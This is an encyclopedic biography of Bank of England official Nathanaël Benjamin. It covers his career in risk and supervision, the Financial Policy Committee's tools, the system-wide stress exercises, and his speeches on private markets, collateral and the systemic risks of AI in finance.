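# Nathanaël Benjamin: career at the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority

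## Benjamin's post and the committee it serves

Nathanaël Benjamin, who goes by Nat, is the Bank of England's Executive Director for Financial Stability Strategy and Risk (FSSR) and a member of its Financial Policy Committee (FPC). He has held both positions since December 2023, and his current term on the committee runs to 3 December 2029. The FPC looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole and acts on them. Benjamin leads the staff who prepare the committee's analysis and also votes on its decisions.

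The Bank of England is the UK's central bank. It sets interest rates, issues banknotes and, through the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises individual banks and insurers. The PRA took over that supervision in April 2013 from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which Parliament abolished after the 2008 financial crisis. The PRA's supervision is microprudential, meaning that it concerns the safety of individual firms, while the work of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is macroprudential, meaning that it concerns the safety of the whole system. Actions that protect one firm can harm the system. A bank that sells assets in a falling market makes itself safer, but if thirty banks sell the same assets at once, the price collapses and all thirty are worse off, even though a supervisor who looked at any one of them might find nothing wrong.

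Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads in this way through the financial system and harms households and businesses. Trouble can spread through contracts as well as prices. Counterparty risk is the risk that the other side of a financial contract fails to pay, so a hedge fund's losses can become its bank's losses. Regulators run stress tests to estimate in advance how firms would fare in a severe but plausible downturn.

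Testing only the banks leaves out non-banks, which are financial firms that do not take deposits, such as hedge funds, pension funds and private credit funds. Benjamin told MPs in January 2024 that non-banks provide more than half of the funding to UK companies. He also described the sector as much more opaque than banking, according to the transcript of the hearing, the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Nathanaël Benjamin to the Financial Policy Committee* (2024).

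### Who sits on the committee

The FPC has 13 members. Six work for the Bank: the Governor, the four Deputy Governors and Benjamin, who is the only one below Deputy Governor. The chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates markets and the way firms treat their customers, is also a member. Five members come from outside the authorities. The last member represents the Treasury and is the only one without a vote.

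The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists the committee's five external members in July 2026 as Stephen Blyth, Jon Hall, Randall Kroszner, Liz Oakes and Carolyn Wilkins. The Chancellor chooses them, as the Bank of England's *Stephen Blyth appointed, and Randall Kroszner reappointed* illustrates. Daniel Pinto, a former vice chairman of JPMorgan Chase, will replace Hall on 4 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Chancellor appoints former JPMorgan vice chairman Daniel Pinto* (2026).

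### What the committee can do

The FPC's first objective is financial stability. Its second is to support the government's economic policy, but by law this is "subject to" the first (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2025). Ministers still press the committee on the second objective. In a letter of 28 October (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026), the Chancellor asked it to deliver its reforms of bank capital rules as quickly as possible and to target better access to home ownership without prejudicing stability.

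The committee exerts most of its influence through recommendations and directions. It can make recommendations to almost anyone, including the Treasury and the industry. The PRA and the FCA may decline a recommendation, but if the committee makes it on a "comply or explain" basis, they must give their reasons publicly. A direction is an order to the PRA or the FCA, and the committee can issue one only over tools that Parliament has already approved, such as limits on mortgage lending.

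The committee also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that it can raise or lower as conditions change. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses first. Banks calculate the buffer as a percentage of their UK lending, weighted by risk. On 19 November 2026 the FPC kept the rate at 2%, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Reappoints Nathanaël Benjamin to FPC Through Dec. 3, 2029* (2026). In the same round of decisions it kept a 13% benchmark for major banks' capital, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

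At his hearing, Benjamin explained to MPs how the buffer works. Banks build it up gradually, when capital is cheap to raise. When losses look likely, the committee cuts the rate so that banks can keep lending when they might otherwise have pulled back to protect their capital ratios. He said a cut could be justified if capital had started to hold back lending, if the risk had gone away, or if losses had become likely, in which case keeping the buffer would make banks hold capital twice for the same loss. He defended 2% as the neutral rate because it leaves room to cut and lets the committee reach a higher rate later in smaller steps.

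Stephen Hammond, one of the MPs, pressed Benjamin on whether any of this had worked. The FPC had cut the buffer rate to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and raised it to 2% in 2023. Yet Benjamin had just told the Treasury Committee that weak demand for credit and tighter lending standards, rather than capital, had recently limited lending. He replied that the cut had made sure there was no constraint, and that the buffer matters because the FPC can release it when it has to. This is a reasonable answer, since insurance works the same way. But it also means we can't learn much about how the buffer would help banks short of capital from a period when they had capital to spare.

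### How it decides, and what it publishes

The committee usually meets four times a year. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), members at the 25 November 2025 meeting first discussed the risks to the financial system, then assessed how well it could withstand them, and finally agreed what to do. They met again on 1 December with the Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC), which takes the PRA's main decisions, to confirm their response to that year's stress test of the banks.

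By law the chair, normally the Governor, seeks consensus and calls a vote only if that fails. The published record nearly always describes what "the FPC" or "the Committee" discussed and agreed, and does not normally attribute arguments to named members. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, publishes how each member voted. An FPC record is therefore good evidence of what 12 people were prepared to agree on, but readers can learn little from it about what Benjamin argued, even on subjects squarely within his job.

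### Appointment and reappointment

The Court of the Bank of England, its board of directors, appointed Benjamin to the FSSR post on 6 November 2023. At the time, he was the executive director in charge of authorisations, regulatory technology and international supervision. The Bank had advertised the post internally and externally. Panels of Deputy Governors and Court members interviewed the candidates, the Governor interviewed the shortlist, and the Court approved the final choice (Bank of England, 2023).

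Benjamin succeeded Sarah Breeden, who left the post to become Deputy Governor for Financial Stability (Robinson, *BOE Appoints Insider Benjamin To FPC, Exec Director*), and he therefore reports to her. His first term on the FPC began on 4 December 2023 (Bank of England, *Nathanaël Benjamin*).

Parliament's Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the Bank, questioned Benjamin on 9 January 2024 to assess his personal independence and professional competence. Its chair, Harriett Baldwin, soon raised his independence, asking whether a career central banker was part of what people criticise as groupthink at the Bank. The committee published its report two days later and, according to EconoTimes, concluded that he met both requirements. The MPs had no veto over the appointment, and Benjamin had already been in the job for five weeks when they questioned him.

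The process for Benjamin's second term was shorter. Andrew Bailey, the Governor, reappointed him after consulting the Chancellor, and the Bank announced it on 4 December 2026, the day after his first term ended. Bailey praised his "valuable contribution across the breadth of the Committee's work", according to EconoTimes. The Bank said it had judged the reappointment on its merits and considered the committee's balance of skills and experience.

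### How FSSR supports the committee

As head of FSSR, Benjamin has to make sure that the FPC operates effectively and prepare the analysis behind its judgements. When staff notice that a market has grown quickly, or that nobody has good figures on it, they collect data, work out how losses there could spread and bring the analysis to the committee, which meets and decides what to do. The Bank then publishes a record of the meeting, usually within about a week. Twice a year it also publishes a Financial Stability Report, which sets out the committee's view of the financial system and what it is doing about the risks.

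Some of the follow-up happens outside the Bank. The government's *Meeting minutes* (2026) summarise a meeting on 26 February 2026 at which the Chancellor and the Governor discussed the FPC's December report. The rest goes back to the staff, who must fill any gaps the members found.

Knowing about a risk does not always prevent a crisis, as the UK found in September 2022. Many pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow against UK government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply, the funds needed cash at once and sold more bonds to get it, which pushed prices down further until the Bank stepped in to buy bonds. Benjamin told the Treasury Committee that the FPC had known about LDI as a potential weakness since 2018. He said nobody had anticipated that this weakness would coincide with such a violent move in bond yields while banks had concentrated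 exposures to the funds.

### The first system-wide exploratory scenario

The Bank uses its system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES) to look for such combinations before they happen. In an ordinary stress test, each bank estimates its own losses. In a SWES, banks and non-banks work through the same imaginary crisis and tell the Bank what they would sell, whom they would stop lending to and where they would expect to borrow. The Bank can then check whether these plans are compatible. If every fund plans to sell and none plans to buy, the plans will fail, even if each seemed sensible to the firm that made it.

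The Bank launched the first exercise in June 2023 and began Round 1 that November, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. The exercise concerned the markets for sterling interest rates and corporate bonds. Benjamin took it over midway and told MPs that it was already bringing in much more data from non-banks than before.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, and the Bank published its conclusions in November 2024. The government bond market held up fairly well in the hypothetical shock, partly because LDI funds had built up larger reserves since 2022. The corporate bond market looked weaker because funds' sales could exceed demand. The exercise also found the kind of mismatch it was designed to detect, as some non-banks were counting on short-term loans that their banks did not intend to make.

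### The second exercise: private markets

In December 2025 the Bank launched a second SWES, on private markets. The main participants in these markets are private equity funds, which buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. Benjamin had singled out private equity as a concern at his hearing nearly two years earlier.

The main reasons to examine private markets are their size and the lack of data on them. Private equity and private credit grew from $3 trillion to around $11 trillion worldwide in a decade, by the Bank of England's figures. Companies with private equity owners account for up to 15% of UK corporate debt and employ more than two million people, a tenth of the private-sector workforce. Over 80% of their debt comes from private credit, leveraged loans (loans to companies that already owe a lot) and high-yield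 bonds, compared with 30% for UK companies in general. Private markets on this scale have not yet been through a long downturn. But the Bank also argues that many of these funds lock up investors' money for years, which gives their managers less reason to sell in a panic.

The exercise has 46 voluntary participants. They include Blackstone, KKR and Apollo, large banks such as Barclays and HSBC, and pension investors such as NEST and the Universities Superannuation Scheme. The private-market managers among them account for around a third of UK private equity buyouts and around half of private credit to companies. The exercise excludes venture capital and commercial property.

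The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes a downturn in which world trade fragments, technology components run short and energy prices jump. Bank staff wrote the scenario under the guidance of the FPC and the PRC, and the Bank sent it to participants in June 2026. UK inflation peaks at 7%. In the second year the Bank's interest rate also reaches 7%, UK output contracts by 4% and UK shares are down 35%. Unemployment later peaks at 7.5%, and growth averages 0.7% from the third year to the fifth. Output falls less than in past crises but recovers more slowly, which is harder for funds that need to sell companies or refinance their loans by a certain date.

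Each participant models how the scenario would affect its portfolio and how it would respond. The Bank adds up the answers, looks for responses that would make things worse for other firms, and reports back on how the group behaved. Firms can then revise their plans in Round 2, which matters because a lender that meant to be patient with struggling borrowers may reconsider on learning that other lenders won't be. The results will still depend on what firms think they would do, and a firm may be less patient when it is losing real money than it was in the exercise.

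The exercise does not pass or fail individual firms, and the Bank will publish only aggregate findings. It planned to release interim results from Round 1 later in 2026 and the final report in early 2027. That is slow for such a fast-growing market. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* attributes the timetable to the need to limit the cost and burden for participating firms. The letter also mentions separate work, including an already published Bank analysis of major UK banks' lending exposures.

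## Education and career to 2023

Benjamin began studying the financial system as a whole fairly late. For most of the 19 years before December 2023, he worked on the risk of large losses within individual institutions, first at banks and insurers and then at the Bank of England. His doctorate dealt with the mathematics of such losses. The Bank of England's *Curriculum Vitae* is the fullest record of these years and lists his education and every post from October 2004.

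The CV is good evidence of titles and dates but weaker evidence of who did what, because many entries begin with a verb such as "led" or "designed" and omit colleagues who worked on the same project. Its list of duties is in effect Benjamin's own account, and other sources confirm only parts of it.

### Education and doctoral thesis

From 1995 to 1998 Benjamin attended the Lycée Louis-le-Grand in Paris, where he studied pure mathematics to prepare for the competitive entrance exams to France's graduate schools of science. He took a BA in mathematics from the University of Paris VI in 1997. He then spent three years at the École Centrale de Paris, a school of science and general engineering that trains industry executives. His last year there overlapped with an MSc in applied statistics at Oxford, where he stayed for a doctorate in applied probability from 2001 to 2004.

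In *Occurrence of exceedances in a finite perpetuity* (2004), Benjamin studied how often, and in what pattern, a financial series crosses a high threshold. He applied the results to Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. A bank that reports a one-day Value-at-Risk of £2m at the 99% level expects to lose more than £2m on one trading day in a hundred.

That figure depends heavily on what the bank assumes about rare days. *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns* describes financial returns as heavy-tailed, which means that very large gains and losses occur more often than they would under the simplest assumption, a normal distribution (bell curve).

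As an invented example, suppose a £100m portfolio has an average daily return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or £1m. If returns are normally distributed, the 99% Value-at-Risk is 2.33 standard deviations and the 99.9% figure is 3.09. If they instead follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, the figures are 2.65 and 5.07. These are the distribution's 99% and 99.9% points, 3.75 and 7.17, divided by its standard deviation of about 1.41 so that the two portfolios have the same variance.

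| Confidence level | A larger loss should occur on | Normal distribution | Student-t, same variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 day in 20 | £1.6m | £1.5m |
| 99% | 1 day in 100 | £2.3m | £2.6m |
| 99.9% | 1 day in 1,000 | £3.1m | £5.1m |

At the 95% level, the fat-tailed portfolio looks slightly safer. The gap is modest at 99% and becomes alarming only at 99.9%, so a bank that tested its model on moderately bad days would find little wrong with it. Yet a loss of more than £5.1m occurs about once in four years of trading under the fat-tailed distribution, compared with about once in 20,000 years under the normal distribution.

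Value-at-Risk also does not measure how far losses might exceed the threshold. In the same example, the average loss on days beyond the 99% threshold is about £2.7m under the normal distribution and £3.7m under the fat-tailed one.

The thesis concerned a further problem, that extreme days tend to cluster. Its title refers to perpetuities, which in probability theory are processes where each value is the previous one multiplied by a random number, plus another random number: X<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub>X<sub>t−1</sub> + B<sub>t</sub>. Some standard models of market volatility have this form. If the multiplier A exceeds one several times in a row, the process climbs and stays high for a while, so it can cross a high threshold many times in a short period.

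Over a long series, these crossings approach a compound Poisson process, in which clusters arrive at random times and each contains a random number of crossings. Mathematicians already knew the parameters of this limit, but they were complex, and real data are finite. Benjamin developed a class of explicit models for finite series with several variables, and a bound on the approximation error.

Clustering changes what a regulator can learn from a quiet year. In another invented case, a bank's losses exceed its 99% Value-at-Risk on 2.5 days a year on average. If those days are independent, about 8% of years will have none. If they come in clusters that average 2.5 days each, with one cluster a year on average, about 37% of years will have none. The bank's model is equally accurate on average in both cases, but when losses cluster, a bank that suffers one extreme loss may have very little time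 to rebuild its capital before the next.

### Risk specialist at the FSA, 2004–08

Benjamin joined the FSA's Risk Review Department in October 2004 as an associate and later became a technical specialist. Banks were applying for permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and he reviewed their models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. Banks had a reason to prefer models that understated risk, because these let them hold less capital.

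According to the Bank of England, he also led the FSA's first reviews of how banks measured counterparty risk on derivatives and securities-financing transactions, and designed its first team for that work. Counterparty risk is harder to measure than the risk on an ordinary loan, where the bank knows roughly how much it can lose. A derivative may be worth nothing today and £10m in two years, so the bank has to estimate both how much the other side will owe and whether it will be able to pay then. The same market move can also increase the debt and leave the other side unable to pay it.

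His policy work included the treatment of portfolios with very few defaults. A bank that has lent to 100 large companies and never seen a default still faces some risk. If each company had an independent 3% chance of default, the bank would have a roughly 5% chance of seeing none. Benjamin also worked on the Solvency II standards for insurers, the monitoring of credit rating agencies and the rules on large exposures to a single borrower.

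Benjamin's CV records that in 2008, during the financial crisis, he took part in crisis management, including on-site control of an unnamed distressed institution under special FSA powers. In *Questionnaire for Nathanaël Benjamin on their appointment to the FPC*, he told MPs that he had been directly involved in managing the failure of the Icelandic bank Kaupthing that year. Neither document identifies Kaupthing as the institution in the CV.

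### Secondment to the New York Fed, 2008–10

In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Benjamin began a two-year secondment to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that supervises many of the largest Wall Street firms. He led reviews of how the biggest investment banks measured and managed market and counterparty risk.

According to his CV, he was also "closely involved" in the design and execution of the 2009 US stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. US regulators estimated losses at the 19 largest bank holding companies under the same two economic scenarios, one of them a deeper recession than forecasters expected, and compared those losses with each company's capital. In May 2009 they published each company's results, which showed that ten of the 19 needed to raise about $75 billion in total.

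Investors at the time did not know which banks were sound, so they had reason to distrust all of them. Naming the weak banks was clearly risky, but investors also learned how large the shortfall was and which banks didn't have one. Benjamin later judged that the test had achieved its objective of ensuring banks had enough capital for the risks ahead. The phrase "closely involved" is fairly modest for his CV, and it seems about right for a technical specialist on loan to an exercise that several US agencies ran together.

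During the secondment he also represented the New York Fed in the crisis response of the Basel Committee, where national regulators agree common standards for banks. The committee's main response was a package called Basel III. According to his CV, Benjamin led an international workstream on the Basel III rules for counterparty risk. In the questionnaire he wrote, slightly more narrowly, that he "led some of the work", though both accounts could be true.

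The rules before Basel III had concentrated on losses from default. But if a hedge fund owes a bank £10m on a derivative and the fund's finances deteriorate, the claim loses value long before the fund misses a payment, and the bank has to record the loss. Banks lost large sums this way during the crisis. Basel III made them hold capital against these falls in value as well as against default.

### Adviser to the risk specialists, 2010–12

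Benjamin returned to the FSA in November 2010 as a senior risk adviser. He advised the director of the risk specialists, and the officials who wrote the rules, on whether banks' and insurers' internal models were technically sound. He also helped to bring serious risks to the attention of senior management and the FPC, which he joined more than a decade later, and he contributed to the committee's original set of tools.

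The Bank of England's shorter staff biography omits this post. It goes straight from Benjamin's return from New York to his job as head of a stress-testing division of the PRA, although 19 months passed between his New York job and that one. Both the biography and the CV describe the later post as a PRA role, but the PRA began work only ten months after he started.

### Risk Architecture and the first UK stress test, 2012–15

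From June 2012 to June 2015 Benjamin headed the Risk Architecture Division, which gave the Bank the means to run concurrent stress tests of major UK banks, in which all the banks face the same scenario at the same time. This makes their results comparable. If each bank chose its own scenario, small losses could mean either that the bank was safe or that its scenario was mild. Adding up the results also shows how the banking system as a whole might fare.

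Banks record loans in different formats and use different definitions, so to run such a test, Benjamin's division had to obtain their data, convert them to a common form, check them and process them. It also needed its own methods to estimate losses, since otherwise the Bank would have had to rely on the banks' own estimates. By the time he left, the division had finished introducing these methods for UK lending and had begun work on trading risks.

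The Bank ran the first test in 2014 on eight large banks and building societies. In the scenario, UK house prices fell by 35% and unemployment rose to about 12%. The main threshold was high-quality capital equal to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. The Bank published the results that December. Only the Co-operative Bank had fallen below the threshold, and it had to submit a new capital plan. The PRA judged that Lloyds and the Royal Bank of Scotland also needed more capital, but it accepted the steps they had already taken or planned.

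According to the Bank of England, Benjamin "jointly led" the design and preparation of the stress test, and he described himself to MPs as one of its architects. According to his CV, he also led the PRA's original data strategy and its first data team during these years. This work followed naturally from the stress tests, which depend on the quality of the data banks submit.

### The Bank's own risks and finances, 2015–21

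In June 2015 Benjamin moved from work on other institutions' balance sheets to work on the Bank of England's own. He set up and ran a new division to oversee the risk that the Bank would lose money when it lent to commercial banks, took securities as collateral or bought bonds. The division was a "second line of defence", a team separate from the staff who did the lending and trading (the first line), which checked their work and could challenge it.

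The division examined major policy proposals, such as new schemes for lending to the market. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Benjamin recalled that challenge and debate were part of every decision the Bank made about market operations. His team also introduced stress tests of the Bank's own balance sheet, similar to those the Bank required of commercial banks.

He worked with the Treasury on a new framework for the Bank's capital, and this work led to a formal agreement on their financial relationship and an injection of capital. Capital allows a central bank to absorb losses on emergency lending without going back to the government each time. Risk management can conflict with that lending, because a central bank most needs to take risks in a crisis, when a cautious risk manager would most like to avoid them. The CV doesn't record whether, or how often, his division's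 challenges changed a decision.

Benjamin was interim Chief Financial Officer from November 2020 to October 2021. He led work on the Bank's annual report and accounts for 2020/21, a year in which the Bank's response to Covid-19 substantially changed its balance sheet. He also led the design of its strategic priorities for 2021–25 and delivered its 2021/22 budget. When MPs asked him for examples of independent thinking, he mentioned challenging Deputy Governors over their budgets, but added that this was part of a chief financial officer's job.

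His review of the Bank's funding, carried out with the Treasury, led to the Bank of England levy, which became part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Before the levy, banks had to leave interest-free deposits with the Bank, which invested the money and used the income to pay for some of its work. That income rose and fell with interest rates, whereas the Bank can set the levy to match its costs.

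### Supervising foreign banks, 2021–23

In October 2021 Benjamin returned to the PRA as Executive Director for Authorisations, Regulatory Technology and International Supervision. He led a new directorate of about 300 staff, which supervised foreign banks in the UK and decided which firms and senior managers the PRA would approve. It supervised firms from more than fifty jurisdictions, according to *Supervision and Data* (2023) by Rebecca Jackson, a director there (Worksmart, *To boldly regulate as no one has regulated before*, 2023).

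The UK operations of a foreign bank depend on the health of a parent that another country supervises. A supervisor in London may see a healthy branch while the group is running out of money abroad. Much of the work therefore involved exchanging information with other authorities. According to the Bank of England, Benjamin chaired a network of senior supervisors from the Bank, the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank.

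The House of Lords European Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2022) records Benjamin discussing this work a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He said that supervisors in different countries shared both data on firms and their own judgements about the main risks. Sam Woods, the PRA's chief executive and Benjamin's superior, said that Benjamin was "on the front line" of these exchanges and oversaw the UK operations of the American banks.

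The directorate probably faced its hardest test in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed in California after depositors rushed to withdraw money, and the Bank of England arranged the sale of the failed bank's UK subsidiary to HSBC for £1. Days later, UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse. Benjamin chaired the Bank of England's supervisory taskforce, which coordinated the supervisors of banks, insurers and clearing houses during market turbulence. According to the CV, he played "a leading role" in the UK's supervisory response. This is plausible because both banks were foreign and had operations in London, but the CV does not distinguish his decisions from those of the Governor, the PRA's chief executive or the officials who handle failing banks.

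At Benjamin's 2024 hearing, Harriett Baldwin told him that firms found the authorisations process incredibly slow. He accepted that there had been a backlog in approving senior managers for several years, but said that it predated him and that the PRA and the FCA had now eliminated it. He had made this a priority for 2023, and his last speech in the post was about authorisations.

### The PRA data strategy and the question of AI

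Regulatory technology, or RegTech, helps regulators collect and analyse data, or helps firms comply with the rules. According to the Bank of England, Benjamin led the design of the PRA's data strategy in this post and oversaw its execution.

Jackson explained the problem the strategy was meant to solve. Banks send the PRA standard returns every quarter, about a month after the quarter ends, so the figures can be four months old when a crisis begins. Supervisors can ask large firms for the more up-to-date internal reports that their managers already use, but each firm defines things differently, which makes it hard to add the reports together and work out who owes money to whom. Standard data would solve this, at a cost to the firms that have to produce them. The PRA's strategy therefore covered which data it collects, how it collects them and how it uses them.

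Parts of the programme were older than Benjamin's appointment, though he may well have designed much of the detail. The Bank of England's *Developing a world-class regtech and data strategy*, its response to an outside review of the future of finance, promised to start using machine learning and AI in supervision. The Bank's *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2021/22* (2021) then announced a RegTech, Data and Innovation Division, partly to improve the PRA's use of both technologies. A year later, six months into Benjamin's time in the post, the *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2022/23* (2022) set out a programme of investment in tools and skills to 2026. It included early pilots that used machine learning to find and display information, and training in digital skills for all PRA staff.

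By May 2023 the PRA's data scientists were developing AI tools to pick out the main points from documents such as board papers, according to Jackson. Another model was used to challenge supervisors' decisions about which firms posed the greatest risk. She said that the PRA was "not ready, or indeed inclined, to create ChatPRA", and that people would continue to make the final decisions.

This is good evidence that the PRA worked on AI while Benjamin was the executive director in charge of regulatory technology, but much weaker evidence of his own part in it. Jackson described herself as the director responsible for the PRA's RegTech agenda and did not credit him with the AI tools, and his CV refers only to "data and technology developments". He presumably knew about the tools and may have approved them, but neither document describes him as building them or deciding how supervisors should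 use them.

Benjamin also did not sign the PRA's main public document on AI from this period. The Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper that the PRA issued with the FCA, asked whether existing rules were enough to manage the risks of AI in finance. Victoria Saporta, the Bank's executive director for prudential policy, signed the foreword with two FCA officials. The paper asked for replies to be sent to a PRA team with both "Data Strategy" and "AI" in its name, so the two subjects were closely linked inside the organisation, but the team's name is not evidence of what Benjamin worked on.

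## What Benjamin has said in his own name

Benjamin has set out his views in a questionnaire for MPs, in evidence to both Houses of Parliament and in several speeches. His main subject is what happens when non-banks borrow heavily and then need cash quickly. The speeches are partly staff work, as is normal for a central bank (he thanked 19 colleagues for help with one), but they are his public position.

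### Priorities on joining the committee

The Treasury Committee asked Benjamin for written answers by 13 December 2023, nine days after he joined the FPC. He wrote that the FPC should choose deliberately which issues to work on, since nobody can predict every risk. He still listed many issues, including non-banks, the first system-wide exploratory scenario, risks that nobody had yet identified, and operational resilience, which is the ability of firms to keep services running when something breaks. He also promised to give at least two speeches a year, and has done so.

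Benjamin wanted to "dial up the focus" on private equity and private credit in particular. Both had grown while borrowing was cheap, and by late 2023 the funds and their companies faced higher interest costs and found it harder to raise cash. Banks lend to both the funds and the companies, and in his experience as a supervisor, they had often struggled to avoid lending too much to connected borrowers. He added that most of this risk was so far arising abroad, but that losses there could spill over to the UK.

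MPs also asked Benjamin for an example of a disagreement with the FPC's consensus. He was in his second week as a member, and replied that he very much supported the committee's agenda. But the FPC had just published an analysis of private credit, and he differed from it in emphasis, writing that his years as a supervisor gave him "greater concerns" about the subject.

In the same answer he wrote that a firm's safety depends "principally, in fact" on the competence and integrity of its leaders and on the risk culture they create. He thought this was as true of non-banks as of banks. At the Treasury Committee hearing in January 2024, Angela Eagle, who chaired part of it, asked whether the UK's senior managers regime, which makes named executives at banks personally accountable for their decisions, should also cover the most important non-banks. Benjamin replied that reforms already under way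 had to come first, above all on the collateral that firms demand from each other. That order is sensible, but it leaves non-banks outside the regime that most directly addresses leadership and risk culture, which he thinks matter most to a firm's safety.

### AI in the questionnaire and at the hearing

Question 15, the last, was whether Benjamin would highlight any other risks. He began with AI and machine learning, and how the financial system adopts them. No earlier question had mentioned AI, so he raised it himself. Because the question covered only risks he had not already discussed, starting with AI does not mean that he ranked it above private equity or the rest of the non-bank sector.

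Benjamin wrote that the use of AI was spreading and could bring significant benefits, including more efficient operations, better risk management, and new products and services. He said that banks, insurers and the supervisors of individual firms all had a part in controlling the risks. But he added that the picture was changing rapidly, and that it was "not clear that sectoral regulation is keeping pace" or that it suited the complexity of the problem. Sectoral regulation means rules for one industry, such as banking, and Benjamin had just spent two years in a senior job at a sectoral regulator.

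He thought wider use of AI could "conceivably" threaten the whole system too. It might amplify herding or other procyclical behaviour, which pushes markets or lending further in the direction they are already going. For instance, if many lenders relied on similar models, a rise in unemployment might lead them all to cut credit in the same week, and more people would then lose their jobs as a result. He also named greater cyber risk and interconnectedness. He called further work on these effects essential and said the FPC would consider them in 2024.

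When Harriett Baldwin asked him to elaborate at the hearing, Benjamin told the Treasury Committee that the public and private sectors were "still in the foothills" of understanding AI. He said the risks at individual firms, where machines would make decisions that people used to make, were a matter for the PRA. For the system as a whole, he again named herding and cyber risk, and he was more specific about interconnectedness, saying that firms might come to depend on the same few suppliers of AI software.

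Baldwin asked whether Benjamin would lead the work. He said it would run across the Bank, with financial stability as one aspect. Drew Hendry, another MP, asked how long it would take to put rules and tools in place. Benjamin replied that regulators already had a toolkit for operational resilience, and that he expected it to take several years "for the use of AI to be decided". When Hendry asked if there was enough urgency, Benjamin said AI had become a higher priority for the Bank.

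This was more reassuring than his written answer, though it dealt with only part of the problem. Rules on operational resilience help when a system fails or is hacked, but they do much less about herding, which can happen even when every firm's model is working as intended.

### Warnings about private equity

Benjamin had worried about private markets before he joined the FPC. In July 2023, when he was still at the PRA, Caproasia's *Bank of England Executive Director Nathanaël Benjamin* (2023) quoted him advising firms to "be very careful" with private equity and private credit. Some firms were expanding rapidly in this business and lending to companies, funds, fund managers and the funds' investors. He saw a risk that they would underestimate their total lending.

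Suppose a bank lends £40m to a software company, £60m to the private equity fund that owns it, and £20m to an investor who offers a stake in the fund as security. Three departments may each record a modest loan to a different customer. If the company fails, all three loans lose value.

Benjamin told MPs in January 2024 that he had pushed the Bank to pay more attention to private equity, which it was already aware of, and that it had done so. When Stephen Hammond asked whether private equity was the biggest risk to UK stability from non-banks, Benjamin would say only that it was a risk to global stability and one of several he was watching. He also thought it had a weakness that private credit did not necessarily share. A private equity fund owns companies, and may have to sell them at an unknown price if its investors want their money back.

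That April, he developed the argument in a speech at Bloomberg, *Not-so-private questions* (2024). Private equity provided about £250 billion of funding to UK businesses, as Zawya's *Crucial need to shine a light on opaque private equity* reported. Benjamin feared that in a crisis, companies could lose this funding and several large banks could suffer simultaneous losses. AIMA's *Bank of England speech explores risk in private markets* (2024), a summary by an investment industry body, also notes his point that private credit funds often lend to companies that private equity funds own, so the two sectors both compete and collaborate.

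### Too little collateral in good times

Three months later Benjamin spoke to the derivatives industry about collateral, the assets that one side of a contract hands over as security. In *Late call* (2024) he argued that collateral had made the system much safer since 2008 but had created two new problems. Firms may suddenly have to find a lot of it in a crisis, and lenders often ask for too little of it beforehand.

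Many funds borrow through repos. A fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later, so the bond is in effect security for a loan. The lender normally pays slightly less than the bond is worth, and the difference is the haircut. With a 2% haircut, a fund needs £2m of its own money to hold £100m of bonds. In the first nine months of 2022 the average haircut for pension schemes' LDI funds was about 0.25%. At that rate a fund needs only £250,000 to hold £100m of bonds, and a 0.25% fall in their price wipes out that money.

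Low haircuts let borrowing build up, and the damage comes when haircuts rise. During the financial crisis, average haircuts on nine types of securities went from less than 1% to almost 50% in about a year. A fund with £1m of its own money can hold £100m of securities at a 1% haircut but only £2m at 50%, so such a rise forces it to sell nearly everything. Benjamin also described Archegos, an investment firm that spread its bets across several banks, none of which saw the full amount. It failed in 2021 after losing about $20 billion, and its banks lost about $10 billion.

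He saw low haircuts partly as a sign of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. In the questionnaire, it was the risk he named straight after AI. At the hearing, Anne Marie Morris asked repeatedly how he would change a culture in which firms expect central banks to rescue them. He mentioned the accountability of senior managers, tougher international standards and clear communication, and she told him that this was "theory, not practice". His speech offered a firmer answer, since larger haircuts make a fund put in more of its own money and so give it more to lose. He also acknowledged that if collateral requirements are too high, businesses may find it too expensive to hedge their risks.

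### Choosing what to worry about

In June 2025 Benjamin returned to the problem he had started with in the questionnaire, how the FPC should choose its subjects. He argued in *Picking what matters* (2025) that financial stability is "only a means to an end", the end being the economic welfare of people in the UK. Under this approach, which he has since called the "pivot to the macro", the committee traces each risk through to the services that households and businesses need, such as loans, payments and insurance, and prioritises the risks that could disrupt them.

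As rules of thumb, he suggested that the FPC ask whether a problem is systemic, whether other authorities are already dealing with most of it, and whether anything has changed materially. The FPC then investigates the risk, acts on it, or monitors it. He said it should not try to guard against every conceivable shock, because that would produce the "stability of the graveyard", with rules so heavy that they stifle growth and eventually weaken the system they protect.

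Mortgages were one of his examples. The FPC lets lenders make up to 15% of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. The share in late 2024 was 7.8%, but some lenders were close to the limit while others made few such loans, so the committee was asking how lenders could use more of the allowance. He also wondered whether tenants who had paid their rent on time for years could safely borrow with a smaller deposit.

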